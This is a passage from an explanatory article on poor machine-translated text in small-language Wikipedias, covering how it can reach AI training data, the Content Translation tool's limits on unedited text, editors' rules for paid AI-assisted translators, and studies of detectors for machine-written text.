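The text is also free for others to copy and reuse. Within a day of the Board's decision to end Wikinews, users began discussing how to move its content and community to another website. Greenlandic speakers could move the surviving articles in the same way if they wanted an encyclopedia outside Wikimedia's control, but they would have to find writers, which Wehr could not do.

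Closure stops new text from appearing at the old address, but programs that copy web pages can still read the Incubator, as they can any other public site. Older copies may matter more, because deleting a page from Wikipedia doesn't delete it from web archives. Many of the Common Crawl snapshots that Penedo and colleagues used predate Wehr's deletions, so articles he removed years ago may still be in the archives from which AI developers build their training data.

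Crawlers may account for much of the traffic to a little-used wiki. The Signpost reported the Foundation's statement that most traffic to Wikinews came from crawlers and other bots. It also noted that, in Wikimedia's own statistics for the previous year, Wikinews's English and Chinese editions had more visits from humans than from crawlers. No comparable count shows who was reading the Greenlandic articles. If most visitors were bots, the articles may have misled few people directly but still reached AI developers.

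The Foundation's paid data service, Wikimedia Enterprise, is another route. It supplies companies with snapshots, which are files of a wiki's pages at a given moment. On 27 November 2025, two months after the Greenlandic edition closed, staff opened a task on Wikimedia Phabricator (2025), the site where developers track their work, to stop producing snapshots of closed projects. By 16 January 2026 they had moved it to a column labelled "MR", which probably stands for "merge request" and would mean that someone had written the code and it was waiting for review.

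A separate task was needed because closing a wiki requires technical changes in more than one place. When developers closed the edition in Norfuk, the language of Norfolk Island, in April 2025, they changed the list that controls which wikis are locked. They then proposed another change for Pywikibot, a toolkit for running bots, which keeps its own list of closed wikis. A commenter on Wikimedia Phabricator objected that the task had ended too early and asked whether there was a checklist for closing wikis, as there was for new ones. Without a checklist, a data service can go on processing a wiki after its editors are locked out.

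Stopping the snapshots would make little difference to the Greenlandic text, since the old wiki is already empty. It would matter more for closed projects that kept their pages, such as Wikinews. Even then, companies could copy the public pages or use files they had downloaded before the closure.

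## What the Wikimedia Foundation says and does

The volunteers on the Language Committee decided the Greenlandic case. The Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers. Runa Bhattacharjee, a senior director at the Foundation, said in Judah's 2025 report that each community decides what its edition contains and is responsible for any machine translation it doesn't want. The Foundation usually considers closing an edition only after a specific complaint. If an edition has no community, the Foundation keeps the platform open in case one forms.

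This position works poorly for an edition without speakers, which could fill with nonsense for years without the Foundation hearing about it, because nobody is there to complain.

One argument against the Foundation intervening is that outsiders shouldn't judge what people write in a language. Foundation staff can't read most of the 340 or so languages that have a Wikipedia. If they deleted articles that looked wrong to them, they would be making the same mistake as the people who posted them, which is making decisions about text they can't read. They might also remove a dialect or spelling that a speaker had chosen deliberately.

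This is a good reason for staff not to delete articles, but the Foundation could restrict publishing without judging any text itself. For example, it could hold new articles as drafts until a speaker of the language approved them. This would still need at least one speaker, as would the milder remedy that might have been tried on the Greenlandic Wikipedia.

The other argument, which also underlies the closing policy, is that speakers can start contributing to an open edition whenever they like. Hardly any Greenlandic speakers did, and an edition filling with bad text gets less inviting every year because the first speaker to arrive has to clean it up before adding anything.

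The Foundation's position works well for the Inari Saami Wikipedia. The edition has 6,400 articles, about 14 for every speaker of the language, and a fluent speaker has copy-edited each of them. A very small community can therefore build a sizeable encyclopedia and control its quality without the Foundation's help. But Inari Saami's revival was well under way before the edition existed, so the edition doesn't show that an open platform will attract a community where there isn't one. Copy-editing every article is also much stricter than anything the Foundation requires.

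### How Content Translation works

The Foundation also builds the Content Translation tool, so its choices affect how machine-translated text gets into the editions. An editor picks an article in one edition and a language to translate it into. The tool shows the original beside an empty draft and fills in each paragraph with machine translation if an engine supports that language pair. The editor then corrects the draft and publishes it under their own account. The software tags the edit, so anyone can later find articles made this way.

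The translations come from outside services, such as Google Translate and Yandex, or from the Foundation's own service, MinT, which it launched in July 2023. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* (2025), MinT runs several openly available translation models, including Meta's NLLB-200, and covers over 200 languages. More than 70 of them had no support from the other services, and 27 of those didn't yet have a Wikipedia.

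This expansion helps most when translators know both languages. At Edinburgh, students on a master's course in translation have used Content Translation for eight years to get practical experience. But the tool is equally available to people who don't know both languages, and the languages that MinT added often have the fewest editors to check the results.

### Limits on unedited text

The tool's main safeguard is a limit on how much of the machine's text an editor may leave unchanged. It compares the finished draft with the engine's output and blocks publication if the unchanged share is above the limit. It can also warn the editor or put the article in a category for others to check. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the tool also takes into account how many paragraphs look problematic, whether the editor marked them as reviewed, and whether the editor had translations deleted in the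 previous month.

The default limit was 99%, which stopped almost nothing except unedited output. A proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator would lower it to 95%, already the reference value on mobile devices. The proposal also lists ten editions whose communities had asked for their own limits. The last column shows roughly how many words an editor would have to change in a 400-word translation.

| Edition | Limit on unedited text | Words to change out of 400 |
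|---|---|---|
| Old default | 99% | 4 |
| Proposed default; Chinese | 95% | 20 |
| Vietnamese, Western Frisian | 90% | 40 |
| Mongolian | 89% | 44 |
| Armenian | 80% | 80 |
| Czech | 79% | 84 |
| Indonesian, Assamese, Telugu | 70% | 120 |
| Kurdish | 45% | 220 |

A very strict limit would block good work. When developers tightened the Indonesian limit, they noted on Wikimedia Phabricator that names, references, templates and short headings often should stay as they are. A good translation engine also leaves less to correct, so the Kurdish limit could force a careful translator to reword sentences that were already fine.

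The limit also counts changes without checking whether they are improvements. Someone who knows no Fulfulde could meet a 95% limit by rewording 20 words at random. The rule catches people who publish without reading the translation, but Lee did read his Inuktitut articles and could have made small changes without improving the grammar.

Communities get a different limit by asking for it. This fits the Foundation's position, but none of the ten editions on the list is among the smallest. An edition with no community has nobody to request a change, so it keeps the default, which is one of the loosest settings.

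A community that requests a change may not get exactly what it wants. Indonesian editors decided to remove machine translation from the tool altogether and filed a request on Wikimedia Phabricator, *Remove Machine Translation from Content Translation on Indonesian Wikipedia*, but the developers preferred to try stricter limits first.

The Foundation's language team adjusts these limits partly according to how many translated articles editors delete. *Variables Affecting Deletion Rate of Articles*, a 2024 analysis, reports average deletion rates of about 3% for articles made with Content Translation and about 12% for other new articles. This favours the tool, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a translated article is usually about a subject that another edition has already accepted, while other new articles include advertising and pages about people's friends.

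The deletion rate is a poor measure of translation quality in the smallest editions. Editors delete bad articles only if they notice them, so an edition that nobody reads will have a low rate however bad its translations are. The quarterly figures in *Deletion statistics comparison* also leave out any edition with 15 or fewer new articles made with the tool in that quarter, because such small numbers are unreliable. This is statistically sensible, but it means the figures may not show a problem in a small edition at all.

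### What editors of the English edition have done

The English Wikipedia has gone much further than adjusting a limit. According to Wikipedia's page on the content translation tool, only editors with accounts at least 30 days old and at least 500 edits can create articles there with Content Translation. The tool doesn't offer them machine translation into English, although a configuration error made it available from at least December 2015 until July 2016.

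The English edition's editors claim that 95% of the articles people made this way needed significant further work to meet its standards. This figure and the 3% deletion rate can both be true, because the deletion rate covers all editions and counts only articles that editors removed. An edition with many editors can repair a poor article instead. The 95% figure depends on the English edition's standards, so it doesn't show what share of translations would be unreadable in another language.

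Restricting Content Translation doesn't stop people from pasting in translations from other tools, and those translations carry no tag. The paid translators whom editors restricted in 2026 worked this way. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, the non-profit Open Knowledge Association (OKA) pays them and has them use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

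Ilyas Lebleu, one of the editors, checked the first few translations on a list and found several problems. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family cited a page of a book that didn't mention the family. Other articles had swapped sources or new sentences with no source, and one on the 1879 French Senate election had new paragraphs whose sources were about something else. Lebleu checked too few articles to estimate an error rate, but hadn't picked out the worst ones.

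The editors decided against a general ban. Instead, an OKA translator who receives four justified warnings within six months for content that its sources don't support will be blocked if it happens again. Other editors may then delete that translator's articles unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for them.

OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, accepted that errors occur, but told 404 Media that translators must check their text against the sources and that senior editors review samples. OKA was also adding a second check, in which a different AI model compares the finished draft with the original. OKA says in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) that human verification is the slowest step and that it pays by the hour, with no quotas or volume bonuses.

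A job advertisement found by 404 Media offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their length. At full hours, that is about $2.30 an hour, with two to eight hours for each article. Two hours isn't long to translate an article and check every source, so this expectation could encourage translators to rush even without a formal quota.

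The rule on warnings depends on editors who can check the translations. In the Inuktitut edition, a careless translator would probably not get even a first warning.

### Whether software can find the text

Software that detects machine-written text would help most where there are no editors to spot it. In two studies, researchers at King's College London and the Foundation tested such detectors on Wikipedia text in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. The tests, in which guessing would be right half the time, compared passages written by people with passages AI models wrote for the same purpose, such as opening a section, summarising an article or making a biased sentence neutral.

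*WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors trained on examples of human-written and machine-generated text were right 78% of the time on average. Detectors without this training, which relied on signs such as how predictable the words are, averaged 58%.

A larger study, *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 detectors on text from six AI models. Four widely used detectors scored above 93% on English articles that a model had written when asked only for an article on a given subject, but between 47% and 73% on more realistic editing tasks. Earlier tests had overstated how well detectors work because they used unusually easy text.

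Detectors that the researchers trained on the realistic tasks did better, except on single sentences:

| Task | English | Portuguese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening paragraph of a section | 86.8% | 83.0% | 85.9% |
| Continuing a paragraph | 85.3% | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Summary of an article | 90.9% | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Making a single sentence neutral | 64.0% | 66.4% | 64.8% |

Whether 90% accuracy is good enough depends on the share of articles that are machine-written. Quaremba and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of new articles may be AI-generated. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of machine-written articles and 90% of the others. At that rate, it would flag 45 of the 50 machine-written articles in every 1,000, but also 95 of the other 950, so about two-thirds of the flagged articles would not be machine-written. In an edition where 600 of 1,000 articles were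 machine-written, it would flag 540 of them and only 40 of the others. If one could be built for a badly affected edition, a detector with the same accuracy would be much more useful there.

Neither study shows that anyone can detect machine-translated articles in small languages. The researchers class Vietnamese as a low-resource language, but it has tens of millions of speakers and far more text than Inuktitut or Greenlandic. They didn't test translation, and Quaremba and colleagues call detecting machine translations important and underexplored.

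Such a detector would be hard to build because it needs a lot of text known to be written by people. For each language, Quaremba and colleagues began with 100,000 articles as they stood before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used 2,700 human-written texts for each task. The Greenlandic edition had only about 1,500 articles at its largest. In a small edition, text from before ChatGPT may also be poor, since people who didn't know the language were writing there long before its release.

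The results for Mistral-7B, a small model that often produced unclear Vietnamese, are more encouraging. The trained detectors recognised its opening paragraphs 98% of the time, while most of the untrained ones did no better than guessing. A detector trained on enough good Inuktitut might spot bad Inuktitut just as easily. Speakers would have to supply the good text, perhaps from books or school materials, because the Inuktitut Wikipedia couldn't.

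### Translation in the Foundation's plans

The Foundation expects to use more machine translation. In *Our new AI strategy puts Wikipedia’s humans first* (April 2025), Albon and Zia rejected replacing volunteers with AI and promised tools that remove technical barriers for them. The plan includes automating the translation of common topics so that editors have more time for what only they can add. The strategy runs from July 2025 to June 2028, and The Decoder noted that it doesn't rule out AI-generated content later.

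This division of labour makes sense for an edition whose editors can check translations of common topics and write about local ones. Without such editors, automation would add more unchecked text unless the new tools require a competent reviewer.

While drafting the strategy, staff discussed how many languages it should cover. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Develop and write the AI Strategy Brief FY26-28* (2023), one staff member asked how few languages would be enough to reach 90% of the world's population. That set would be unlikely to include languages like Inuktitut. Another argued that machine translation should be an exception and serve every language, but acknowledged that many languages have almost no digital text outside Wikipedia for training a model. A new translation model for those languages would have to learn largely from Wikipedia pages that bad translations may already have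 damaged.

The same staff member's more promising suggestion was to translate articles for readers on demand. The staff member argued that no community can write and maintain everything, so readers should be able to get the rest from other editions through machine translation, and local editors could concentrate on local subjects. The Foundation was already working on such a project, called MinT for Readers.

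For small languages, showing readers a machine translation without storing it as an article has clear advantages. If the page is clearly labelled, readers know that a machine produced the text. The translation also improves when the engine does, whereas a bad article stays bad until somebody fixes it. The edition's own articles remain the work of its editors, which makes them more useful as training data. A poor engine still produces poor Greenlandic, but nobody has to find and delete it afterwards.

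In Abstract Wikipedia, another Foundation project, editors would record an article's content once in a language-independent form. Software would then turn it into sentences using rules that people had written for each language, rather than anything learned from text. This resembles the rule-based translation that Trosterud preferred for minority languages. A speaker who wrote a correct rule for, say, Greenlandic verb endings would improve every article that used it, so an hour spent on rules would achieve far more than an hour spent repairing one garbled page. However, a wrong rule would affect just as many articles, and each language would still need a few people who knew it well enough to write the rules.
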